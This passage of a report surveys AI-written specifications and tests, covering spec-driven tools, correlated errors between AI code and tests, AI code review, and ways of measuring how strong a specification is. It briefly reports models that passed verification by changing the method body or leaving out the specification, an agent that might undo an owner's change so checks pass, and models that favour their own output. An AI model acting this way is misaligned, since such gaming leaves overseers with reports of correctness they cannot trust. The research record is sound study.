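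Next, the model writes a specification in Lean with a separate clause for each requirement, and Lean checks it against the tests. In the list [1,2], each number occurs once, so they tie. If the specification accepts the wrong one, the record shows that the fault is in the tie rule, and the model rewrites only that clause. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to write new tests that break the specification.

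On VERINA, a set of programming tasks with its own hidden tests, the full procedure raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. When the model criticised and revised its own specification without tests, it reached only 72.2%. The smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 29.3% to 27.0% with this kind of self-criticism but rose to 50.3% with the full procedure. Opus reached 73.8% when the procedure left out both splitting up the description and linking failed tests to requirements.

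The procedure works well when the description has one right reading. In these experiments, an AI also wrote the program that produced the expected outputs for the model's own tests. If the AI misread the request, that program would probably share the misreading, and the repairs would bring the specification closer to it. For an ambiguous request, the list of requirements is perhaps the most useful product, since a client who can't read Lean could still read "if two elements are tied, return the smaller one" and object.

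### Prose specifications in Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl

Commercial tools mostly have the agent write the specification in prose rather than formal logic. Their makers call this spec-driven development. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, searched GitHub in July 2026 and found such specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, almost all first added in 2025 or later.

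Amazon's Kiro writes three text files: requirements, a design, and a list of tasks. The requirements are user stories, short statements of what a user wants, each with acceptance criteria ("given this situation, when this happens, then the result is that"). In one of Kiro's own demonstrations, a small browser game, it writes the user stories and waits for the user to finish changing them before it starts on the design. Kiro's *From chat to specs* adds that users can edit the files before any code exists.

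GitHub's Spec Kit has more stages. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) lists them as a constitution (general rules for the project), a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and then the code. GitHub expects the user to check the result of each stage. Tessl goes further and treats the specification as the thing to maintain. Each specification file corresponds to one code file, which carries a comment that it should not be edited.

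In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes trying Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025, when Tessl was still in private beta. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit wrote so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed the code, and she thought she could have built the feature in the same time with ordinary AI assistance.

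The agents didn't always follow the files either. Spec Kit's agent took notes on the classes in the existing code, then treated those notes as instructions and created the same classes again. Tessl generated different code from the same specification on different runs, and Böckeler had to keep making the specification more precise to reduce the variation. She still thinks it is often worth writing some specification before the code, and does so herself. The tools have changed since, so her complaints about particular files may be out of date.

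More fundamentally, a computer can't check code against prose the way it can run a test. One of Kiro's user stories for the small bug asked the function to "handle edge cases gracefully", and someone has to decide what "gracefully" means before any program can pass or fail. Lahiri considers Spec Kit's specifications useful for tracing decisions but impossible to check mechanically. Another AI can compare the prose with the code, but Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues point out that it may accept the code because an ambiguous requirement allows several implementations. For example, a program that counts 30 days from delivery and one that counts them from the order date both fit the shop owner's sentence.

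A written specification can also contradict the tests that come with it. The whenwords project consists of a specification and a set of tests, from which anyone's agent can generate the code. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) reports that a contributor noticed the specification required rounding up in several situations where three of the tests required rounding down. An agent can't satisfy both, and only the project's owner can decide which one is wrong.

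These tools therefore depend heavily on the person who approves the files. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 266 active repositories. Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most of the tool users read them only in part or had other agents review them, and nearly everyone relied on tests that agents wrote. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though some people may have discussed the files elsewhere. Approval in this setting often doesn't mean that a person has read the whole specification.

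Abdo and Brom's workflow is stricter. An AI reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and the user must then approve the document in words before the next stage begins. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the first review found a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents. Some of these may have been false alarms, and Abdo and Brom studied only their own projects, with no comparison group. Even so, the result is a reason not to approve an agent's first draft without checking it.

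### Costs and benefits

Most of the practitioners interviewed found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Some also found that drafting a specification with an agent clarified their own intent, because reading the draft showed them how the agent had understood them and what they hadn't yet decided. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from this clarification than from the agent having a specification. If so, a long specification that nobody reads would provide little of the benefit.

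One team on Reddit, which Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues quote, reported that the approach typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that the approach had improved the code.

Controlled comparisons are more encouraging, though the gains are modest. *CodeSpec* (2026) tests an agent that works from specifications a computer can run. On 200 tasks that each add a feature to existing software, the agent's code passed an average of 49.9% of the tests, compared with 41.1% for Claude Code using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent completed only 28 of the 200 features, compared with 23 for Claude Code and 25 for Mini-SWE-Agent. It cost $0.16 per task, compared with $0.10 for Claude Code and $0.09 for Mini-SWE-Agent, the cheapest agent in the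 comparison.

In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents that first wrote out a program's expected behaviour wrote more thorough tests but used 38% more tokens. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) added steps to Spec Kit that check each document against the existing code. Over 128 runs, an AI judge's average rating rose by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both versions used specifications, so the comparison doesn't show whether having one helps.

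Somebody also has to update the specification when the software changes, for example when a 30-minute session is extended to 60. In the repositories that Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues studied, 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded commit (a saved change). This figure doesn't show how many were out of date, because many of those files were records of finished work that didn't need revising, and moving a file hides its earlier history. The interviewees did complain that specifications go out of date.

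### Whether the AI should make the client's decisions

The case for generated specifications is mainly practical. Few clients can write a formal specification, and Lahiri points out that verification tools can't be used without one. An agent can draft one in minutes, and if the client would otherwise have none, even a partial specification may catch some bugs.

When the AI writes the specification, it makes decisions that belong to the client. Here it chose when the 30 days start and kept the odd half-cent for the shop. But it would have made the same choices if it had gone straight to the code, where the owner would be even less likely to find them. A specification at least lets the AI write down its assumptions where the client can see them.

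The objection is stronger once people rely on the specification. If a programmer later notices the problem with broken items and changes the code to refund them in full, the generated postcondition will fail. An agent told to make all the checks pass might well undo the change, because the file doesn't distinguish the owner's requests from the AI's oversights. Böckeler's agent duplicated code because of a similar confusion between notes and instructions.

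Labelling each clause as stated or assumed would help, because an agent could then ask about the assumptions instead of enforcing them as rules. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. For the refund rule, the owner would have to answer six questions, which would probably take a few minutes. The broken items would still be missed, unless the other questions reminded the owner of them.

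## When the same model writes the specification and the code

If nobody asks the shop owner those questions, the AI has to answer them itself, once when it writes the specification and again when it writes the code. Checking the code against the specification then compares the AI's two sets of answers. This can catch a mistake that the AI made in only one of them, so the value of a pass depends on how often the AI makes the same mistake in both.

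### Two ways to share a mistake

Suppose the owner means that a return on day 30 still counts, but the AI reads "within 30 days" as "in fewer than 30 days" and writes:

```python
def refund(paid, days, opened):
    if days >= 30:
        return 0
    return paid // 2 if opened else paid
```

The model can misread the sentence again when it writes the tests, so the tests repeat the mistake. Even in a new session without the code, it may well write `assert refund(2000, 30, False) == 0`.

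The tests can also repeat a misreading because the model copies it from the code. A language model generates each word from all the text in its context, including code it has already written. A model that would have read the sentence correctly without the code may instead copy `days >= 30` into the test's assertion.

The client can't tell from the assertion whether the model copied it from the code or misread the request the same way twice, but the remedies differ. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests prevents copying but not a repeated misreading, which needs a clearer request, a different reader or an answer from the owner.

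### Tests written before and after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has seen faulty code. It used five models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) and three sets of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). Each task comes with a description, a correct reference program and a test suite.

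The models wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers looked for faulty ones. They discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, because such faults are easy to find. For each task, they kept the remaining faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests in two workflows. In one, the faulty program appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own answer, as it would if someone asked a coding assistant for a function and then for tests. In the other, the model started a fresh session with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

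Tests written from the description detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. All five models detected more faults without the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

A further comparison suggests that copying was the reason. In fresh sessions, the researchers gave the models the description, the code or both. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by another 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, so the description made almost no difference to a model's tests once it had the code.

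Asking the model to reason step by step about the expected behaviour first (chain-of-thought prompting) or to question and correct its own draft tests (chain-of-verification) didn't help. When the model could see the code, tests written with either method had a fault detection rate 13.4 points lower than tests from a plain prompt with the description alone. Summarising the code first was slightly worse than either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults.

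Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem either. It was between 95% and just over 99% for every model in both workflows. Often, fewer of the tests written from the description than of the code-aware tests used an input for which the faulty and correct programs give different results. The code-aware tests therefore seem to have had revealing inputs but wrong expected answers. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't examine the expected answers directly, but they ruled out the number of tests and the coverage as explanations.

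The advantage held on MBPP with three weakened versions of each description, which left out information, used vaguer words, or changed the syntax and formatting. Tests from the weakened descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests from the description and the code together. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original. These results are encouraging for clients who write short requests, but MBPP consists of simple, familiar functions, for which the usual reading is nearly always right, and it includes no unusual rules like that of a shop that counts the 30 days from the order.

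The 25% and 14% are poor estimates of how often generated tests catch bugs in general, because most of the models were small and well behind the current best, and the researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to find. The difference between the workflows is more informative than either figure. Still, the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these misses were probably repeated misreadings and others untested inputs, but the study doesn't separate the two.

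### What a pass is worth

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs, 200 of which are faulty, and for now that no correct program fails its tests. Tests that catch 25% of the faulty programs stop 50 of them. The other 150 pass, as do the 800 correct programs, so 15.8% of the 950 passing programs are faulty. Tests that catch 14% stop 28, which leaves 172 faulty programs among the 972 that pass (17.7%). Without tests, 20% of the programs would be faulty.

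The better workflow detects nearly twice as many faults, but it lowers the share of passing programs that are faulty by only about two percentage points. To bring that share down to 5%, the tests would have to catch about 79% of faulty programs.

Real tests also reject some correct programs. Let f be the share of programs that are faulty, d the share of faulty programs that fail the check, and a the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct programs that fail it. Then

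share of passing programs that are faulty = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

If d and a are equal, the result is f, so a pass gives the client no information about whether the program is correct. If the tests written from the description rejected 20% of the correct programs, 640 correct ones would pass, and 150 of the 790 passing programs (19.0%) would be faulty. That is worse than the 17.7% for tests written after the code, assuming those tests reject no correct programs. The assumption is fairly plausible, because tests copied from a program rarely reject it. The two workflows would have the same share of faulty programs among those that pass if the tests written from the description rejected about 13% of correct programs.

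Generated tests often reject correct programs. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote tests from descriptions in a single step, and only 35% to 70% of the tests passed on the correct program, depending on the model and benchmark. Of the 100 invalid tests the researchers examined, 28 required behaviour that nobody had asked for, and another 12 resulted from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions.

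A client who threw away every program that failed a test would therefore lose many good ones. In practice, an agent usually edits the code or the test until the test passes. Unless the client has provided something that shows which of the two is wrong, the agent may edit the wrong one.

### Specifications written from faulty code

Copying also affects formal specifications. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro programming-contest problems, each with a C program, and asked for a specification for verifying the program. The program was wrong in 903 cases, but the researchers didn't tell the models this.

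In 2,709 attempts, the models produced 1,730 specifications with valid syntax. Of these, 185 (10.7%) let the wrong program pass. The researchers ran the specifications on test cases to find out why. They classed 111 as misled, meaning the specification described what the faulty program did, and 74 as too weak to exclude the fault. Only 676 attempts (25%) gave a specification that the researchers could class as faithful, but they could not classify another 501.

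The low 10.7% offers limited reassurance, because even when given the problem and a correct program, the models wrote a specification that passed verification in only 18.5% of attempts. The easiest programs, those without branches or loops, give a better idea of the risk. Verification succeeded for 60% of the correct programs in this group, and 29% of the valid specifications for wrong programs accepted the fault. For programs with nested loops, only 5 of 424 specifications accepted a wrong program, but only 6 of 516 attempts on correct programs succeeded.

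At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 programs were faulty, the check would pass about 14 faulty programs and 148 correct ones, so 8.5% of the passing programs would be faulty. That share is lower than in either test workflow, but the check would also wrongly reject 652 of the 800 correct programs.

One of the correct programs shows why a copied specification is easy to verify. The problem concerns a shape that starts as one cell and grows at each step by every cell that shares a side with it. The program calculates the number of cells with the formula 2n(n−1)+1. When given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal the same formula, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When also given the problem statement, the model wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula agrees with that definition.

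Checking the program against a specification copied from it compares a formula with itself. If the program had mistakenly contained 2n(n+1)+1, the copied specification would have contained the same mistake, and the check would have passed just as quickly.

However, hiding the code makes correct programs harder to verify. The models' specifications verified 22.7% of the correct programs when written from the code alone, but only 9.3% when written from the problem and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). Verifiers need hints about loops and memory, which are hard for a model to write for a program it hasn't seen.

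One compromise is to have the model write the precondition and postcondition before it sees the code. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this, and the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680. Adding up to three rounds of repair raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5's total fell from 256 to 251. The researchers suspect that repair can make a specification fit the faulty code more closely. The model could still change its conditions after seeing the program, so locking them first, as Li and Wang did with their theorems, might work better.

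People wrote the faulty programs in this study, so the models weren't checking their own mistakes. A model that also wrote the code might do worse, since it could misread the problem both when writing the code and when writing the specification, as well as copy errors from one into the other.

### When agreement is evidence

If the model produces the code and the specification separately, agreement between them is still some evidence that they are correct, because a slip such as a swapped variable is unlikely to occur in both. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the code and the specification each tend to be and how strongly their errors are correlated.

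Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for two checkers that each judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate checkers always fail together. Some values for two equally accurate checkers are:

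| Each checker's error rate | Correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Agreement is somewhat better evidence of correctness for software than the table suggests. Two wrong answers to the same true-or-false question always match, but a program can be wrong in many ways, so two faulty answers about it may disagree.

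*Clover* (2023) describes a system that compares code, its formal annotations and its docstring (a short plain-language description kept with the code). A program verifier checks whether the code satisfies the annotations. For the other comparisons, a language model reconstructs one item from another. For example, it writes new code from the annotations alone, and the system runs both programs on sample inputs. This can expose a weak specification. If the annotations for the earlier sorting task required only an ascending output, the new code would probably keep the duplicates, and the results would differ. But the system won't detect a misreading that all three items share.

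Agreement between the code and the specification alone can mean very little, because almost any code can satisfy a weak specification. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) started with 374 AI-written Dafny programs that had passed verification against AI-written specifications. In 253 cases (68%), the pair of program and specification didn't fit the tests for the same task.

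The tool ProofRover identifies which facts the program, the specification and the tests have in common. It keeps those and repairs the rest until all three agree, a method called program-proof co-evolution. Where this succeeded, the postconditions rejected 27% of deliberately altered outputs before the repairs and 88% afterwards. Repairing programs and specifications without tests barely helped (48% before and 51% after, on a different group of programs). ProofRover brought all three into agreement in only 30% of the 253 cases, but it used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old.

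The tests had this effect partly because the tool treated them as correct. For example, the AI wrote a function that finds the first odd number in a list. The program returned -1 if there was none, but the AI's specification didn't cover that case properly. If a trusted test expects -1, the tool adds that rule to the specification. If the test expects some other number, the tool changes both the specification and the program. So whoever writes the trusted tests decides what the program should do, and if the AI writes them, the tool makes the specification and the program match the AI's answer.

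Taherkhani and colleagues use agreement to filter out bad tests. Their method, ConVerTest, generates several programs and, separately, a set of tests from the same description, then runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs. It then takes a program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards every test that this program fails. The share of valid tests rose from 51–77% to 84–91%, and the method kept at least 89% of the valid tests.

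The method can also discard correct tests. Suppose the AI writes ten refund programs and ten tests. Seven programs refuse a refund on day 30, and three allow it. Seven tests don't involve day 30, two correctly expect a refund on that day, and one wrongly expects no refund. The larger group of programs passes eight tests and scores 8 × √7 = 21.2. The smaller group passes nine and scores 9 × √3 = 15.6. ConVerTest would choose the larger group and throw out the two correct day-30 tests.

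Checking that the specification and the code agree catches mistakes that the model makes occasionally but misses those it makes most of the time. The check works best when the request has one natural reading and the specification and code come from separate sessions. It is least reliable for unusual requirements, which a client has most reason to worry about.

### Separate sessions, different models and human authors

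A separate session is the easiest way to gain some independence. It prevents copying as long as the model can't open the code, but agents that can read files may open it. In an experiment by Zietsman (2026), the Gemini command-line tool read the specification files on the computer before it answered, and Zietsman had to repeat the runs without file access.

Each additional test from the same model adds less than the one before. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if tests tend to catch the same faults, n tests are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between tests. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine. If each test has a 10% chance of catching a fault, even an unlimited number at that correlation would catch only about 65% of faults. The paper also reports that models'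 programs pass the models' own tests much more easily than official ones.

A different model might read the request differently, but the gain is less certain. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, partly by extracting the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one extraction method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, against 9.8% for the same family), and with another method it was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). In the table above, halving the error rate helps much more than this drop in correlation, so an accurate second model is probably a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

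*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the models have no publicly stated relationship. Both studies used questions and claims rather than specifications, so they give only a rough idea of what a second model adds in software work.

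Ma and colleagues found that human programmers make more varied mistakes than language models, whose errors cluster tightly. Simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, improved AI-written test suites. The share of problems for which a suite caught every known wrong program rose from 11.3% to 15.1%, and from 23.4% to 28.0% when a correct program supplied the expected outputs.

Those hints came from contest programmers, and few clients could match them at finding awkward inputs. But the client knows what the software is for. One test from the shop owner, `assert refund(2000, 30, False) == 2000`, would expose the day-30 mistake, which tests from the same model might repeat, however many it wrote.

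### Whether AI review is circular

Many teams have an AI review the finished code instead of writing a specification for it. Zietsman argues that without an external reference, this review is circular, because the reviewer checks the code against itself. A reviewer from the same model family will also tend to miss what the code's author missed. Zietsman tested the argument in three small experiments, each with five Python functions that contained one planted bug. The reviewers examined each function five times without a specification.

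The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as off-by-one errors, and Claude caught all of them in every run. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that review is circular. Claude's training had taught it how such functions normally behave, which gave it a reference outside the code.

The other experiments used code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. In the second, Claude caught three bugs in all five runs and a fourth bug in four of them. In every run, it missed a function that used a straight line to calculate interest rates between two dates, although the bond market uses a different curve. In the third, four AI reviewers caught 57 bugs in 100 reviews. One function had swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude identified the swapped values as the official ones in all five runs, while Gemini caught the mistake every time.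 None of the four reviewers ever caught a violation of a medical coding rule.

Zietsman's test scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, which was inevitable because they targeted exactly those bugs. The experiments support the narrower claim that an AI reviewer is unreliable about rules that are in neither the code nor the reviewer's training data, such as a company's unpublished refund policy.

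A reviewer usually also has the client's request, which can help a lot. Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model works through a program in plain language and judges whether it meets the problem statement. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. If 20% of all programs were faulty, 1.8% of the programs it accepted would be faulty, compared with 8.5% for the formal specifications. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini accepted 20% of the wrong programs. In this test too, people had written the faulty programs, and contest problems leave little room for interpretation. A model reviewing its own code against two sentences from a shop owner would probably do worse.

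Models may also be biased towards their own work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. She tested them on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The result may not carry over to code, because a reviewer can run it. Newer models won't necessarily fix the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

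Zietsman's remedy is an executable specification, but an executable specification can still contain the AI's misreading, as `assert refund(2000, 30, False) == 0` does. To be independent, the specification has to include something that the client supplied or corrected.

De Moura wants a different kind of separation. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, he argues that a vendor who supplies both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest. This is a reasonable worry, since the vendor benefits when its AI's code passes. For proofs, however, an open checker matters more than a separate vendor. De Moura himself calls for an open-source checker with a core of a few thousand lines and several independent versions, and with such a checker anyone could rerun the proof. (He also has an interest here, as the creator of Lean.)

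De Moura also writes that proving exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof then fails. That works if the code and the specification are based on different assumptions, but a formula copied from the code into the specification would pass any vendor's checker.

Using another vendor's model to review code or write tests can help, as Gemini did with the swapped fuel reserves. But different vendors' products may run on closely related models. Amazon Q, one of Zietsman's four reviewers, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and missed the swapped reserves just as Claude did. A client who wants a second opinion on Claude's code should check which model the other product uses.

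## Testing a generated specification before relying on it

Besides asking another model to find faults in a specification, a client or an AI can test it, much as programmers test code. The tester takes an input with a known right answer, then checks that the specification allows that answer and rejects wrong ones. This doesn't require a finished program, so it can expose a bad specification before the AI writes code to match it.

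### Soundness and completeness on a set of examples

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) turns this idea into two measures. Both use a set of examples, each pairing an input x with a correct output y. As before, S(x) is the set of outputs that the specification allows for x.

A specification is sound on the examples if it allows all the correct outputs:

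y ∈ S(x) for every example (x, y)

To measure completeness, the tester changes each correct output into several wrong ones, for instance by dropping a number from a list or turning true into false. The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects:

completeness = (altered outputs not in S(x)) / (all altered outputs)

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, because a specification that allows everything is sound but 0% complete, and one that rejects everything is 100% complete but not sound.

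If the postcondition is ordinary code, the computer can run it on each example. For logical contracts that it can't run, Lahiri replaces the function's body with fixed values, so that the input is always x and the output always y, and uses a program verifier to check whether the resulting program meets the specification. Even this can be difficult. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier may have to check every smaller number.

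### The common-elements specification

One of Lahiri's examples is a request for the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for it, which in simplified notation is:

```text
for every x:  x ∈ result  ⟹  (x ∈ a  and  x ∈ b)
no value occurs more than once in result
```

The researchers who reviewed this specification by hand labelled it strong, but a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it. The first condition allows only values that are in both lists, and the second allows each of them at most once. The specification never requires a shared value to appear. If the two lists are [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the client expects [2,3], but the specification also accepts [], [2], [3] and [3,2].

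The repair is to change ⟹ ("only if") to ⟺ ("exactly when") in the first condition. Both 2 and 3 must now appear, which leaves [2,3] and [3,2]. A client who doesn't care about order would accept either.

To calculate the completeness of both versions, we can alter the correct output [2,3] in four ways:

| Output | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] (correct) | Allows | Allows |
| [] | Allows | Rejects: 2 and 3 are missing |
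| [2] | Allows | Rejects: 3 is missing |
| [2,3,4] | Rejects: 4 is not in the first list | Rejects: 4 is not in the first list |
| [2,2,3] | Rejects: 2 occurs twice | Rejects: 2 occurs twice |

Both versions are sound on this example. The original rejects two of the four altered outputs, so its completeness is 50%. The repaired version rejects all four, which raises completeness to 100%.

The repair has to keep the second condition. In a later article, Lahiri gives only the ⟺ line as the corrected specification. If that line replaced both original conditions, [2,2,3] would pass and completeness would be 75%.

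The score also depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. With only [2,3,4] and [2,2,3], the faulty original would have scored 100%. If the tester had included [3,2], the repaired version would have scored lower for allowing a correct answer. A score below 100% is therefore a reason to look at the outputs that passed, but it doesn't prove the specification is wrong.

Lahiri was able to apply the measures to 64 of 153 Dafny specifications, with three examples for each and up to five altered outputs per example. With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 66% and those labelled weak scored below it. At least three of those labelled strong were too weak, including the common-elements specification. Another, for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference be larger than the result,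 so any sufficiently large number would pass.

Some of the examples were wrong too. Someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed the soundness check.

### Four measures for preconditions and postconditions

The common-elements specification has no precondition, but many specifications do, and testing only the outputs can miss a bad precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* demonstrates this with a specification built to accept all the correct outputs in its tests and reject all the wrong ones, even though its precondition excludes every input it needs to accept. A proof against this specification would cover none of those inputs.

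Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, therefore test the two parts separately. Some of these researchers had worked on the dataset in which the common-elements specification was "strong", and Lahiri is a co-author. Their tool, Spec-Harness, works on specifications for Java methods and calculates four scores:

| Measure | Share that it reports | Fault behind a low score |
|---|---|---|
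| Postcondition correctness | Correct outputs allowed | The postcondition is wrong or too strong |
| Postcondition completeness | Altered outputs rejected | The postcondition is too weak |
| Precondition correctness | Valid inputs accepted | The precondition is too strong |
| Precondition completeness | Invalid inputs rejected | The precondition is too weak |

One example is a method that swaps the case of letters and returns any other character unchanged. A model's specification for it passed verification despite two faults. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program could turn "b" into "Q", and it put no limit on the result for an uppercase letter. The precondition has to become weaker and the postcondition stronger, which an AI wouldn't learn from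 a single overall score.

Spec-Harness also handles failed proofs more carefully than Lahiri's method, which counts an altered output as rejected if the verifier can't prove that the specification allows it. The verifier might fail to find a proof even when the specification does allow the output. Spec-Harness therefore tries to prove that the specification allows the output and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the check doesn't count.

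### What the verifier had accepted

Misu and colleagues applied Spec-Harness to 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted, for methods from two benchmarks of 120 and 662 tasks. They used five examples per task and got the expected outputs by running a reference program.

The scoring rules gave 25.7% of these specifications zero on all four measures. Most of them (22.7% of the total) had no postcondition, so they did not constrain the result. In the others, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked the wrong program. Only 35.6% of all specifications scored at least 75% on both postcondition measures. Another 18.9% allowed every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the altered ones.

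Two classical tools that don't use language models failed in different ways. One of them, Houdini, fills templates with a method's variables to produce many candidate conditions, then removes those that the verifier disproves. Its specifications passed verification more often than those of any other approach, on 94.2% of the smaller benchmark and 66.9% of the larger. But the verifier assumes that preconditions are true, so Houdini never removes them, and contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input in the tests. Its specifications reached 75% on both postcondition measures for only 2% of tasks on the smaller benchmark and 0% on the larger.

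Daikon, the other classical tool, tended to produce specifications that described only the runs it had recorded. For a method that calculates absolute values, a typical postcondition was that if the input was one of three observed numbers, the result was one of three observed outputs. This is true, but the client learns nothing from it about any other number.

Language models produced about 95% of the specifications, using three published sets of prompts. With two of these sets, about a third of the verified specifications had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% for the other set. In the most extreme case, an older model passed verification on 255 tasks by returning the Java code without adding any specification. Only the models changed the code. This happened with 840 of their specifications, and in 657 of these the model had changed the method body. A client can detect such changes by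 comparing the code before and after.

The models in this part of the study included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the newest models write. The measures are also imperfect. Two doctoral students judged 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and the 75% rule matched their judgments on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, which the rule for postconditions does not detect.

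Misu and colleagues then gave the scores to newer coding agents as feedback and tested the results on different examples. With Codex, the share of tasks with a verified specification that reached 75% on both postcondition measures rose from 60% to 75% on the smaller benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a sample of the larger one. Claude Code's share rose from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, although the second gain may be due to chance. But Claude Code's specifications passed verification less often (down from 86% to 74%, and from 68% to 45%) because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. Tasks took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long across the agents tested. For a client, the extra failures seem preferable to proofs of weak specifications.

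### A testing procedure

The tests fit into five steps, which start with the cheapest:

1. Check that the specification isn't vacuous.
2. Run examples with known correct outputs.
3. Try altered outputs and altered programs.
4. Look for a trivial program that passes.
5. Compare the specification with one written independently.

**Vacuity.** The tester should first check that there is a postcondition and that the precondition accepts at least one input the client expects to use. In Dafny, the tester can also add `assert false` where the preconditions apply and run the verifier. The verifier can prove this assertion only if the preconditions are contradictory, meaning no input satisfies them. This check usually takes seconds and would expose Houdini's contradictory preconditions. But *DafnyCert* warns that the verifier may miss a contradiction, so an input that satisfies the precondition is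 better evidence.

**Known examples** catch specifications that are too strong and some that misread the request. The main drawback is that someone has to spend time working out the right answers. If an example fails, that person also has to check the example itself, as with the cube of 5.

**Altered outputs** catch specifications that are too weak, and a computer can generate them from the same examples. However, a fixed list may not include a wrong output that the specification accepts.

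*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, a system that reduces this problem by searching for outputs other than the correct one that the specification allows. It tries random outputs and small changes to the correct one. In one case, a function had to report whether a list was in ascending order, or would be after moving some elements from the front to the end. A draft specification required the list to have this property if the result was true, but set no condition for false results. For [1,2,3] the correct result is true, but the search found that the specification also allowed false. A program that always returned false would have satisfied it. This is the same mistake as in the common-elements specification, and replacing ⟹ with ⟺ fixes it here too.

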